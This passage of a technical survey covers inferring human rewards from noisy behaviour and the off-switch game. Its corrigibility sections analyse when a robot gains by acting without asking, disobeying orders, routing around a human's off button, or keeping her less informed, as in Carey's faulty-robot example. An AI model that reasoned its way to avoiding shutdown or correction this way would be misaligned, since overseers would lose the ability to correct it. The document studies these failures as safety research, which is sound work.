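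One suggestion is to look at how the human reaches a decision. For example, suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls. She may want his money and think her cards are better. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think his cards are better because he plays confidently. Both explanations fit the same action, but their rewards are exact opposites. If we could see that she estimated her chances from the cards alone, the first explanation would be the natural one. For a human Alice, this would require identifying which processes in her brain represent the cards, which nobody can do at present.

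Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the human's planner from data with as few assumptions as they could. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough, because a human who minimises the reversed reward in every task also fits the data. They therefore also assumed either that the robot knows the reward in some of the tasks or that the human is close to optimal.

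The planner in their experiments is a neural network whose layers imitate the steps of value iteration. Simulated humans moved through 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. There were six kinds of human, including short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted by nearby rewards, each simulated with and without Boltzmann noise. When some rewards were known, the network learned how the humans plan from 7,000 policies with known rewards, then inferred the rewards for 1,000 others. When no rewards were known, it first learned to imitate a simulated optimal agent, and then the planner and rewards were adjusted together on 8,000 policies. The score is the share of the maximum reward that a robot earns if it plans with the inferred reward.

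| How the robot gets its planner | Average over 12 simulated humans |
|---|---|
| Assumes an optimal human | 67.0% |
| Assumes a Boltzmann human | 79.7% |
| Learns it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns it, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learns it with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row is close to what we would expect from the theorem. The other rows favour learning, but all five robots use the neural network, which is a poor planner. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation and tested it with an optimal human, the score was 98.1%, compared with 86% to 89% for the learned planners. They conclude that learning the bias improves the score by less than using the network lowers it. That result reflects the limits of 2019's networks as much as the merits of learning the bias.

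The table also averages two very different results. A robot that expected an optimal human scored 8.5% when paired with a Boltzmann human, while one that expected a Boltzmann human scored 73.9% when paired with an optimal one. In the kitchen, too, assuming too few errors was worse than assuming too many.

Using tasks with known rewards is still a popular approach. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on such tasks and learning to infer rewards directly from it, without a separate model of the human. Like the earlier methods, this assumes that the person will err in the new task as she did in the old ones.

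The robot could also use several kinds of feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes six, including ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations, as choices from different sets of options. The human with the bread habit might reach for the wrong jar every evening and still point to the soup when the robot shows her pictures of two finished dishes. If so, the robot can infer from the disagreement that one kind of feedback is biased, but not which one. Pointing is also behaviour, and a sufficiently odd planner could produce any combination of reaching and pointing from any reward. More kinds of feedback therefore help only if the robot can assume that some are more reliable than others.

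### Measuring the error rate for each kind of feedback

Earlier work mostly used one fixed β for everything, often 1. Ghosal and colleagues instead estimated a separate β for demonstrations, for comparisons between two routes, and for emergency stops, where the human decides when to halt the robot. They told the human which reward to pursue, recorded her feedback, and chose the β that made that feedback most likely.

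The simulated tasks used a 10-by-10 grid with tiles of four colours, each with its own reward. The robot fitted β on five pieces of feedback for each of four known rewards, then inferred a new reward from five more. For very noisy humans, the fitted β led to much better plans than the default β̂ = 1, and the plans were nearly as good as those made with the true β. When the default was too low instead of too high, the plans were hardly worse.

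Part of the explanation is that when a human's choice earns her d less than the best option, the likelihood of her true reward is at most exp(−β̂·d), so with a high β̂ a single large error counts heavily against the true reward. Ghosal and colleagues also argue that a low β̂ is safe with a perfectly rational human, because her true reward is then a maximum-likelihood estimate for any β̂, but their proof omits the normalising sum Z and the claim does not hold in general. For example, a rational human who values tomatoes only 0.1 above the rest picks them every time, and a robot with β̂ = 2 infers a large difference in value. Their own results fit this objection, since the robot's plans stayed good when β̂ was too low but its estimates of the reward parameters were further off.

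Fitting β also helped with humans who were not Boltzmann-rational but were short-sighted or judged a route mainly by its best moment, though not with those who were too optimistic about their luck. When humans had both of the first two biases, the robot lost 37% of the achievable improvement over random behaviour with β̂ = 1, 11% with the fitted value, and 5% with the exact model of the biases.

In a small study, seven people gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls under time pressure, and made comparisons with as much time as they liked. The fitted β improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people got nearly right anyway. The gain was clearest when the robot could choose what to ask for (p = 0.0001), because a robot that knows a person is bad at demonstrating can ask her to compare instead. In simulation,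 this gain held even when she was equally noisy in both. Below a certain β, a comparison was more informative than a demonstration because it gave her fewer uninformative ways to answer. The p-values deserve some caution because they come from 35 trials with seven people.

The obvious weakness is the calibration. Ghosal and colleagues admit that it requires assigning someone a reward to pursue, and people may err differently when playing for points than when making their own dinner.

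### When the human model is slightly wrong

Calibration cannot make the human model exact, so the robot's designers need to know whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the reward the robot infers. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give two answers in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the model gives the human's actions their true probabilities and grows as the model's probabilities move further from the true ones.

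Hong and colleagues first prove that a nearly correct model of the human can still lead the robot to infer a very wrong reward. If actions are continuous, then for any set of demonstrations and any model, there is a human who differs from the model as little as one likes in every state, and for whom the squared distance between the true reward and the inferred one is more than half the largest possible. The construction changes her behaviour only at the exact actions in the data, so it looks contrived, and they think it is unlikely to occur in practice.

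Their second theorem adds the condition of strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward for something has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make that action attractive again. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most 2/c times the KL divergence averaged over the states she visits, where c measures how sharply her behaviour responds to the reward. A better human model therefore guarantees a tighter limit on the error. They mention a simple navigation problem that violates the condition. Their analysis also assumes that perfect knowledge of the human would identify the reward, so it does not address the problem of Armstrong and Mindermann.

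In their experiments, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the robot's model of the human became more accurate. This held in small grids where the simulated human was short-sighted or underestimated how often she would slip. It also held in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, including when the simulated player was still learning the game. They also recorded ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad, and trained a policy to imitate them. As they moved the robot's model from a near-optimal player towards this policy, the robot's estimate of the pad's position steadily improved.

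The Boltzmann human with the weak bread habit shows how much such a bound guarantees. The KL divergence between her behaviour and the robot's model is only 0.016, yet the robot still picks the wrong dish. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the error in the inferred values but doesn't guarantee that they come in the right order. She preferred the right dish by only 0.1, so a small error is enough to reverse the order, and she loses correspondingly little by getting the wrong one.

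### Where the results conflict

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, report much worse results when the robot has a wrong model of the human, and surprisingly good ones when it has the right model. They simulated eight kinds of irrational human by changing one part of the Bellman update at a time, such as the discount factor or the probabilities of good outcomes. In 20 random decision problems with 64 possible rewards each, a robot that knew the exact bias inferred the reward from up to 30 observed steps. For seven of the eight kinds, some degree of irrationality made the inference better than with a perfectly rational human.

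The reason is the same as in the tomato example, where a Boltzmann human's mistakes showed how much she cared. A rational human often acts the same way under many different rewards, while an irrational human's actions may differ. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in almost the same way under all four, and the robot gained only 0.004 of a possible 1.39 nats of information about her reward. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and the robot gained 0.70 nats from watching her.

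When the robot instead treated these humans as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, it could do worse than if it had learned nothing and kept its prior. Ghosal and colleagues found that a Boltzmann model often copes well with biased humans, but they fitted β, and a robot that assumes a value as high as 10 treats most of what a biased person does as deliberate. In their own test with short-sighted humans, an assumed β of 5 did worse than 1, and 0.5 came close to the fitted value. Much of the damage in the earlier experiment may therefore come from setting β too high rather than from the Boltzmann model itself. A high β cannot explain all of the damage, though, because fitting β did not help with the optimistic humans. Chan, Critch and Dragan also found that a robot that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong degree often did far better than one that used the Boltzmann model, which agrees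 with Hong and colleagues that an approximate model can be good enough.

There is a sharper disagreement about β itself. Ghosal and colleagues call the effects of overestimating it dire, but by the test in Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a wrong β does no harm. Skalse and Abate study a robot with unlimited data and count two rewards as equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. They prove that this happens exactly when the rewards differ by potential shaping, by a shift of reward between the possible outcomes of an action, by a positive scale factor, or by some combination of these. A wrong human model is harmless by this test if the real human always behaves as the model would with an equivalent reward. A wrong β qualifies because a human with β = 0.2 behaves just like one with β = 2 whose rewards are a tenth of the size, and rescaling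 rewards doesn't change how they rank policies.

Each result holds in its own setting. Skalse and Abate's robot can compensate for a wrong β by shrinking the reward, and it has unlimited data. Ghosal and colleagues gave all their rewards the same length, so their robot could not make this correction, and it had to act after five pieces of feedback, when overconfidence does the most damage. The kitchen robot that ended up with "no preference" was in a similar position, since it had no hypothesis in which she wanted soup only a little.

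The bread habit fails Skalse and Abate's test however much data there is, because a Boltzmann human with the habit behaves like someone who really prefers bread. The test doesn't apply to a wrong ε, because it requires that the model could have produced the observed behaviour under some reward. No reward makes a human with ε = 0.1 pick her favourite ingredient 62.5% of the time.

*Supervised Reward Inference* cites Skalse and Abate, as well as Hong and colleagues, as evidence that reward inference is brittle. This only partly reflects the view of Hong and colleagues, who consider their worst case contrived and their experiments encouraging. Those experiments used either biases that the researchers could vary smoothly or ten players of one game, and the robot had to infer a single number in each.

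## The off-switch game: whether to defer to a human who sometimes chooses at random

In the off-switch game, the robot still has to work out what the human wants, but her errors also change what it should do. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the game to study when a robot has a reason to let a person switch it off. A robot that accepts this kind of correction is called corrigible.

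Suppose the robot is considering adding chillies to the soup. This would be worth U to the human, who knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act without asking, which earns U.
- It can switch itself off, which earns 0.
- It can wait, which means telling her the plan and letting her decide. If she lets it go ahead, they earn U, and if she switches it off, they earn 0.

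Let U⁺ = max(U, 0) be the gain if the action is good and U⁻ = max(−U, 0) the loss if it is bad. Acting is worth E[U⁺] − E[U⁻]. A rational human stops exactly the bad actions, so waiting for her is worth E[U⁺]. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting or switching itself off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this holds even when the robot is highly confident in its plan.

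The argument requires her decision to depend on U. If she pressed the switch at random, her choice would give the robot no information about U, and the robot would do at least as well as waiting by picking the better of acting and switching itself off.

### How much random error the robot should accept

An ε-greedy human lies between these two cases. She has only two choices, and half of her random picks are right by luck, so she makes the wrong decision with probability ε/2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not analyse this human, and the formulas and numbers for her below are arithmetic from the payoffs of their game. The value of waiting is

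(1 − ε/2)·E[U⁺] − (ε/2)·E[U⁻].

Subtracting the value of acting shows that waiting is at least as good as acting when

E[U⁻] / E[U⁺] ≥ ε / (2 − ε).

The same comparison with switching off gives E[U⁺]/E[U⁻] ≥ ε/(2 − ε). Both conditions fit into one formula for Δ, the advantage of waiting over the better alternative:

Δ = min(E[U⁺], E[U⁻]) − (ε/2)·E|U|.

The first term is what a rational human's veto would be worth, and the second is what her slips cost.

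Suppose the chillies are worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. Then E[U⁺] = 9 and E[U⁻] = 1, so acting is worth 8 and waiting is worth 9 − 5ε. The robot should wait only if ε is at most 0.2. When ε = 0.2, the human makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, as often as the robot would if it acted alone. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should leave the decision to whichever of them errs less often. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) recasts the game in terms of the probability that the human acts rationally and the probability that she prefers the action to the off switch.

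When gains and losses differ in size, the robot has to weigh a human's errors by their size as well as count them. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses a robot deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner, an example from Stuart Russell. In one version, the robot's probability distribution for the booking's value is uniform between −10 and 90. Booking immediately is worth 40 in expectation, and waiting for a rational owner to decide is worth 40.5.

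| Robot's belief about U | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a rational human | Largest ε at which it should wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 (90%) or −10 (10%) | 8 | 9 | 0.20 |
| +10 (90%) or −50 (10%) | 4 | 9 | 0.71 |
| Uniform from −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 0.62 |
| Uniform from −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.024 |
| Normal, mean 10, standard deviation 10 | 10 | 10.8 | 0.14 |
| Certainly +10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

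In the fourth row, the robot would book an unwanted hotel 10% of the time, but it should stop asking if its owner gets more than about 1.2% of her answers wrong. An unwanted booking loses only 5 on average, whereas wrongly refusing a good one loses 45.

In the chilli example, the threshold of ε = 0.2 is also the point at which, after a "stop" from the human, the robot would think it equally likely that she would like or dislike the chillies. With a higher ε, it would still expect her to like them after she had told it to stop. Her answer is still informative, and a robot that could hear it and then decide for itself would lose nothing by asking. But in the off-switch game her answer is final, so the robot avoids asking. Neth makes the general point that a robot can value learning about its owner's preferences and still not defer to her, if her signals can be misleading. He suggests that a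 noisy channel might turn some of her yeses into noes, and the arithmetic is then the same, with ε/2 as the chance of mishearing her.

### When errors depend on the stakes

The human whom Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did analyse is Boltzmann-rational. In the notation used so far, she lets the action go ahead with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βU)). (They write 1/β for β, so their β grows with her noise.) For a normally distributed belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they prove that

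Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·P(correction).

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and a correction is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly her approval depends on the action's value. The second term is what the robot would lose if corrections were random. The robot should therefore wait if it is unsure and the human is fairly careful, and act or switch itself off if it is confident and she is noisy. If μ is zero, waiting is optimal however noisy she is.

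An ε-greedy human errs equally often whatever the stakes, but a Boltzmann human errs less often when the stakes are higher. Suppose β = 1 and the chillies are worth +1 or −1, still with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. A Boltzmann human then decides wrongly 27% of the time, so waiting is worth 0.63 and acting is worth 0.8, and the robot should act. If the chillies are worth +10 or −10, she is wrong about once in 22,000 decisions, and the robot should wait. With an ε-greedy human, the robot should wait in both cases if ε is below 0.2.

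This is because a Boltzmann human's chance of a mistake falls faster than the resulting loss grows. Her expected loss on an action worth U is |U|/(1 + exp(β|U|)), which never exceeds about 0.28/β. The ε-greedy human's expected loss is (ε/2)·|U|, which has no limit. If every possible gain and loss grows in proportion, so does the value of the human's veto. That value eventually exceeds the Boltzmann human's expected loss, but the ε-greedy human's expected loss grows at the same rate as the value of her veto, so the decision whether to defer stays the same.

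The choice of noise model therefore matters for safety, because an off switch is most important when the stakes are high. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. In their model, the car knows what it should do and the toddler has a very low β. But a toddler doesn't judge driving any better when the stakes are higher, so a β fitted to her choices of toys would greatly overestimate her reliability in traffic. The ε-greedy model describes her better, while the Boltzmann model is more plausible for a tired adult who ignores trivial questions but pays attention to serious ones.

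A designer could try to make any robot defer by giving it more uncertainty than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this and found that the robot deferred more but got less reward. It got the most reward when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior, and excess uncertainty reduced its reward more when it had more actions to choose from.

### Errors in one direction

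In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) try to avoid assuming normally distributed beliefs and Boltzmann noise, which they consider unrealistic. They treat an irrational human as a rational one whose goals vary at random. With probability p she maximises her true utility, and otherwise she minimises it. This covers every possible mistake because she has only two options. An ε-greedy human has p = 1 − ε/2.

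They let p differ between good and bad actions. If p⁺ is the probability that she allows a good action and p⁻ the probability that she stops a bad one, waiting is worth

p⁺·E[U⁺] − (1 − p⁻)·E[U⁻].

The robot should prefer waiting to acting when p⁻·E[U⁻] exceeds (1 − p⁺)·E[U⁺], so missing a bad action and vetoing a good one count very differently. (The printed theorem has one wrong subscript, but its proof reaches this condition.) In the chilli example, acting is worth 8. With a permissive human who approves every good action but catches only half of the bad ones, waiting is worth 8.5, so the robot should ask her. If she is instead overcautious, catching every bad action but also vetoing 15% of the good ones, waiting is worth 7.65 and the robot should act without asking.

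Wängberg and colleagues claim that five statistics determine the robot's choice for any belief and any kind of irrationality: the chance that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the human's reliability in each case. This is true only if the human's reliability doesn't also depend on the size of U, as it does for a Boltzmann human. Suppose β = 1 and U is +1 or +19, with probability 0.45 each, or −10 with probability 0.1. She allows good actions 87% of the time on average. Calculated from the five statistics, waiting is worth 7.8 and acting is worth 8, so the robot would act without asking her. But nearly all her mistakes happen when U is +1 and little is lost, so waiting is actually worth 8.9 and the robot should ask.

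### A robot that may disobey

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives an order from a human and then decides whether to follow it. The human gives one order per round, and the rounds are independent, except that the robot learns about her preferences from all her orders so far. The paper measures the robot's obedience, which is the probability that it follows the order, and its autonomy advantage, which is its expected extra reward compared with a robot that always obeys.

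"Should Robots be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot always obeys if and only if the human is rational. This is consistent with the threshold of 0.2, below which the robot left the decision to an imperfect human, because the robot in the off-switch game decides only once. Over many rounds, a robot with a correct model learns what the human wants, so E[U⁻] shrinks for the actions it prefers, and so does the ε it should accept. Eventually it follows her orders only when they are right. The noisier she is, the larger its final advantage over a robot that always obeys, but the longer it takes to reach that advantage, because it learns less from each order.

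Milli and colleagues ran simulations with ten possible actions per round, each described by ten features, and a Boltzmann human with β = 0.5 whose preferences were weights on those features. The robot acted on the maximum-likelihood weights, the ones that made her orders most probable. It mostly obeyed at first, because a maximum-likelihood robot follows any first order that would be optimal under some weights. The theoretically optimal robot, which averages over its beliefs, may refuse even the first order. Milli and colleagues see this early obedience as a reason to prefer the maximum-likelihood approximation, since a robot has the least evidence for disobeying at the start.

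The approximation is also more robust to a wrong β because it can offset the error by rescaling the weights. The optimal robot can't rescale them freely because its prior favours weights of a certain size.

Giving the robot the wrong features did more harm. A robot with irrelevant extra features was more obedient than it needed to be but eventually reached the full autonomy advantage. A robot with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. For example, a cooking robot that considers taste and price but not allergies will treat an order to leave out the nuts as a mistake.

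Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys for a number of rounds, ten in their simulation. For each order, it computes the maximum-likelihood weights from that order alone and checks whether they would have led it to take the ordered action. If the rate of agreement is clearly below 100%, some orders cannot be explained by any weights the robot can represent, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, a robot using this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

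### Carey's objection

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that a shutdown button should not depend on the robot's beliefs being right, because it is meant for cases when something in the robot is broken. In his example, a risky action is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on θ, and a safe one is worth 1. With probability 10%, a programmer has made a sign error that makes the robot believe the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Such a robot takes the risky action whatever the human orders. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of all cases, which is enough that she loses on average under any strategy.

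Adding a shutdown button doesn't help. The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ, but it rates the action as good for every value of θ it considers possible. E[U⁻] in the threshold is therefore zero, and the robot has no reason to defer to a human who might make a mistake.

Hard-coding the robot to obey the off button helps as long as the robot can't avoid situations in which the human can press the button. If it can, it may avoid them because she sometimes acts at random. In Carey's example, the robot assumes that she picks a random action with some probability below 1%. The faulty robot believes that a rational human would never stop it but that this one might do so by accident, so it takes a route on which she has no button. A large reward for being shut down would prevent this, but the robot would then also switch itself off when it was working properly. Compensating it for exactly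 what it expects to lose from being shut down works only if avoiding the button has some other disadvantage for the robot.

Carey also doubts Milli and colleagues' test. A robot that can't distinguish between two actions may predict every order correctly during the trial rounds and then take the wrong action each time afterwards. He prefers a small, verified shutdown module that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong, and that the robot has no incentive to remove.

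In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) reply that the guarantee does depend on its assumptions, and show that it can also fail if the game has several rounds or if there is a penalty for asking. (In the chilli example with ε = 0.1, waiting is worth only 0.5 more than acting, so any penalty above 0.5 is enough.) But they note that the robots in their examples typically pause or look for more information and rarely carry out a plan that the human has rejected, so corrigibility may "fail gracefully". Carey's faulty robot does not fail gracefully, since it immediately takes the action that loses 50. Gleave answers Carey more directly in a comment on the post, arguing that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, and that strict corrigibility may not be desirable because nobody wants an assistant that asks before every minor action. He accepts that a robot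 that has become certain of something false will no longer listen to the human.

Another commenter suggests giving the robot a wider range of models, so that it never becomes so certain. Suppose the faulty robot in Carey's example gives a 1% probability to its reward having the wrong sign, and the human can only let it continue or stop it. If the robot assumes ε = 0.01, her order to stop raises that probability to about 50%, the expected value of continuing becomes −11, and the robot stops. If it assumes ε = 0.1, it treats the order as an error and continues. A small initial probability of a wrong sign therefore protects her only if the robot also assumes that she rarely errs. The robot's models must also include the mistake that was actually made, and Carey argues that no designer can include every possible mistake, because reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable.

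### When the robot knows something the human does not

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that a robot without any faults may have reason to bypass even a rational human. In their game, each player sees only part of the situation. The human wants to delete some files and knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The robot knows whether the code it has obtained is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

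| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which earns 1 on average. The two earn 1.75 if the robot instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Running old code is fairly safe, and a human who knows the robot's policy can infer from being asked that the code is new.

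Deference remains optimal if the human knows everything the robot knows. But Garber and colleagues construct a variant in which telling her more makes the robot defer less. When she can see only the first digit of her version number, the best robot always asks. When she can see the whole number, the best robot runs one of the two types of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. They also consider a human who infers nothing from being asked. Giving her more information can lower the payoff, so the robot has a reason to keep her less informed.

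All these robots defer only when doing so increases the expected reward. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi instead makes deference a separate objective that ranks strictly above the robot's task, and proves that such a robot is corrigible in a single round of the partially observable game. If deference always comes first, the robot will also wait for a human who answers at random. In the chilli example, this would reduce the expected reward from 8 to 4.

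## The cooking game: value iteration with a human who errs

In the off-switch game, the robot can compare its three options with a short calculation. In the cooking game, it has to choose among conditional plans that run over several turns, and the human can err on every turn. A mistake may mislead the robot about the dish if it comes early, or spoil a nearly finished dish if it comes late. Malik and colleagues found a way to plan for such a human while trying to speed up planning for a rational one.

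### The older reduction and its size

Each player's best behaviour depends on the other's, so a planner can't work out one and then the other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues solved this with an imaginary coordinator, an idea from the theory of decentralised control. The coordinator sees everything that both players see, but it doesn't know θ. On each turn it gives the robot an action and the human a decision rule. The rule assigns an action to every possible θ, for example "bread if you want a sandwich, tomatoes if you want soup", and the human takes the action assigned to the dish she wants. The coordinator's problem is then a POMDP in which its observation is the human's last action.

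The trouble is the number of actions. A human with |Aᴴ| actions can follow |Aᴴ|^|Θ| different rules, and the coordinator can combine each of them with any robot action, which gives it

|Aᴴ|^|Θ| · |Aᴿ|

actions in total. In the kitchen with bread, meat and tomatoes, each player has four actions, including doing nothing. With two dishes there are 4² = 16 rules and 64 coordinator actions. A third dish raises this to 256, and with ten dishes there are more than four million, although the robot can still only do four things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves warned that the reduced problem has a much larger action space.

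The reduction also doesn't naturally allow for a human who errs, because the coordinator assumes that she follows her rule. If her chance of an error depends on how much reward the error would lose, the coordinator can't predict how she will act on a rule until it knows her Q-values, and those depend on the rest of the plan.

### The modified Bellman update

Malik and colleagues use the fact that the human has full information. Once the robot's conditional plan is fixed, she faces an ordinary decision problem, so the planner can compute the value of each of her actions without searching through her decision rules.

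Value iteration works backwards, so by the time it reaches a given turn, it already has the α-vectors of all the plans for the turns that follow. Let σ be a plan that starts with robot action aᴿ and continues with the further plan v(aᴴ) if the human takes action aᴴ. As before, the state s includes θ. The update then has three steps:

1. Read the human's Q-values off the α-vectors: Q(s, aᴴ) = Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) × α_v(aᴴ)(s′), where the sum runs over next states and α_v(aᴴ) is the α-vector of the further plan.
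2. Use the human model to turn the Q-values into a probability π(aᴴ | Q) for each of her actions.
3. Back up the value: α(s) = R(s) + γ × Σ π(aᴴ | Q) × Q(s, aᴴ), where the sum runs over her actions.

If she is rational, all the probability falls on her best action, and the last step becomes

α(s) = R(s) + γ · max Q(s, aᴴ).

If she is ε-greedy with n actions, it becomes

α(s) = R(s) + γ · [(1−ε) · max Q(s, aᴴ) + (ε/n) · Σ Q(s, aᴴ)].

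For a Boltzmann human, the sum uses her Boltzmann probabilities. The rest of the algorithm doesn't change.

In the rational form, the max gives the human's best action separately for each θ. Together these actions form the best decision rule, which the older method could find only by trying every rule, so the planner now chooses among only |Aᴿ| actions. Malik and colleagues prove that this reduces the time and memory for one step of value iteration by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|, which is 16 in the kitchen with two dishes. Planning for a human who errs has the same complexity as planning for a rational one.

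Errors build up over the two turns of the matching plan from the empty counter (meat now, then whatever she made), which was worth 1 for either dish with a rational human. Suppose she is ε-greedy with ε = 0.1, so she takes her best action with probability 0.925. A soup-lover who began with tomatoes needs to add bread on the last turn to get soup, so her position before that turn is worth 0.925. On the first turn, tomatoes have a Q-value of 0.925 and everything else has a Q-value of 0, so the plan is worth 0.925² = 0.856. The value for a sandwich is the same, so the α-vector is (0.856, 0.856). For a Boltzmann human with β = 5, it is (0.959, 0.959).

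The first-turn Q-value of 0.925 accounts for a possible error on the second turn, unlike the optimal Q-values of Ramachandran and Amir. The human in the update also knows the robot's plan, including how it would respond to actions she doesn't take. A real cook would have to guess this from experience with the robot.

Malik and colleagues require that the human's choice depend on her Q-values. Without this requirement, the update would still be well defined for any human whose action probabilities the planner knows, but a human who ignored her Q-values would also ignore what the robot was about to do, and the game would no longer be interactive. The requirement allows many models besides ε-greedy and Boltzmann, but not a learning human.

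### A kitchen with three signals

This invented example is small enough to work out by hand. The human wants either soup or a sandwich, and the robot initially considers the two equally likely. She first picks tomatoes, picks bread or waits, and the robot then serves soup, a sandwich or a safe dish. Soup or a sandwich is worth 1 to her if she wants it and 0 otherwise, and the safe dish is worth 0.87 either way. Her action affects the outcome only by influencing what the robot serves, and rewards are not discounted (γ = 1).

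The robot can respond to each of her three actions with any of three dishes, so it has 3³ = 27 plans. The coordinator would pair each plan with each of the 3² = 9 decision rules, for a total of 243 pairs. The modified update evaluates each of the 27 plans once for each dish she might want.

Take ε = 0.3 and the plan "tomatoes: soup, bread: sandwich, wait: safe dish". A human who wants soup has Q-values of 1 for tomatoes, 0 for bread and 0.87 for waiting. The update gives

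0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 0 + 0.87) = 0.887.

The value is the same if she wants a sandwich, because the plan treats the two dishes alike. Always serving the safe dish earns 0.87, so the robot does slightly better by paying attention to her. If it treats waiting as a second signal for a sandwich, the plan is worth 0.8 when she wants soup and 0.9 when she wants a sandwich, or 0.85 on average. This is less than 0.87, so the robot would do better to ignore her and serve the safe dish.

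| Robot's plan | α-vector at ε = 0.3 (soup, sandwich) | Value, rational human | Value, ε = 0.3 | Value, ε = 0.4 | Value, Boltzmann, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes: soup; bread: sandwich; wait: safe dish | (0.887, 0.887) | 1 | 0.887 | 0.849 | 0.951 |
| Tomatoes: soup; bread or wait: safe dish | (0.974, 0.783) | 0.935 | 0.879 | 0.860 | 0.899 |
| Always the safe dish | (0.87, 0.87) | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
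| Tomatoes: soup; bread or wait: sandwich | (0.8, 0.9) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.992 |

With a rational human, the first and last plans tie. She has no need to wait under either, so the robot's response to waiting doesn't affect the result. An ε-greedy human with ε = 0.3 waits by accident 10% of the time, so the response matters. The first plan is worth 1 − 0.377ε, which falls to 0.87 when ε is about 0.345. When ε is higher than that, the robot should always serve the safe dish.

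At even odds, the second plan is never the best, because its value is exactly halfway between those of the first and third plans. But with ε still at 0.3, the second plan is better than the first if the robot starts out more than about 54% sure that she wants soup. The last plan isn't the best under any belief at this ε, so value iteration discards it as dominated.

For the Boltzmann human, the last plan is the best of all 27. Under the first plan, waiting gets a soup-lover the safe dish, which is nearly as good as soup, so she waits 34% of the time. Under the last plan, waiting gets her a sandwich she doesn't want, so she picks tomatoes 98.7% of the time. The safe dish reduces the harm from each error for both kinds of human. It doesn't make an ε-greedy human err more often, but it does make a Boltzmann human err more often, and here the extra errors do more harm than the safe dish prevents.

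Waiting can be a good signal. When Malik and colleagues solved a game with soup and a sandwich for a rational human, she added tomatoes if she wanted soup and waited if she wanted a sandwich, although waiting would waste a turn if she were cooking alone. Adding an ingredient that also belongs in soup might have confused the robot. In the three-signal kitchen, too, the plan "tomatoes: soup, wait: sandwich, bread: safe dish" earns 0.887 with the ε-greedy human. The last plan in the table does worse with her because it leaves no action free to trigger the safe dish.

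### Where the belief update enters

The planner uses the robot's belief only when it averages the α-vectors to compare plans, not in any of the three steps of the update. That average still accounts for what the robot infers from the human's action. Under the first plan in the table, with ε = 0.3, a soup-lover picks tomatoes with probability 0.8 and a sandwich-lover with probability 0.1. By Bayes' rule, a robot that sees her pick tomatoes believes she wants soup with probability 8/9, or 88.9%. Serving soup is then worth 0.889, slightly more than the safe dish. If she waits, the odds stay even and the safe dish is clearly better. She picks tomatoes or bread 90% of the time and waits 10% of the time, so the plan earns 0.9 × 0.889 + 0.1 × 0.87 = 0.887, as before. At the threshold of ε = 0.345, the robot's belief in soup after tomatoes is 87%, so soup and the safe dish are worth the same.

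During play, the robot uses the same human model in Bayes' rule, so what it infers from her action depends on its own plan. This dependence complicated an earlier solution in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017), which derived a Bellman equation for a game in which a Boltzmann human sees the robot's action before choosing her own. Because the robot's next action in that game depends on its belief, her Q-values depend on what the robot will believe after her action. That belief depends on how likely she was to take the action, which depends on her Q-values. Each backup therefore has to find a fixed point at which the Q-values, likelihood and belief are consistent.

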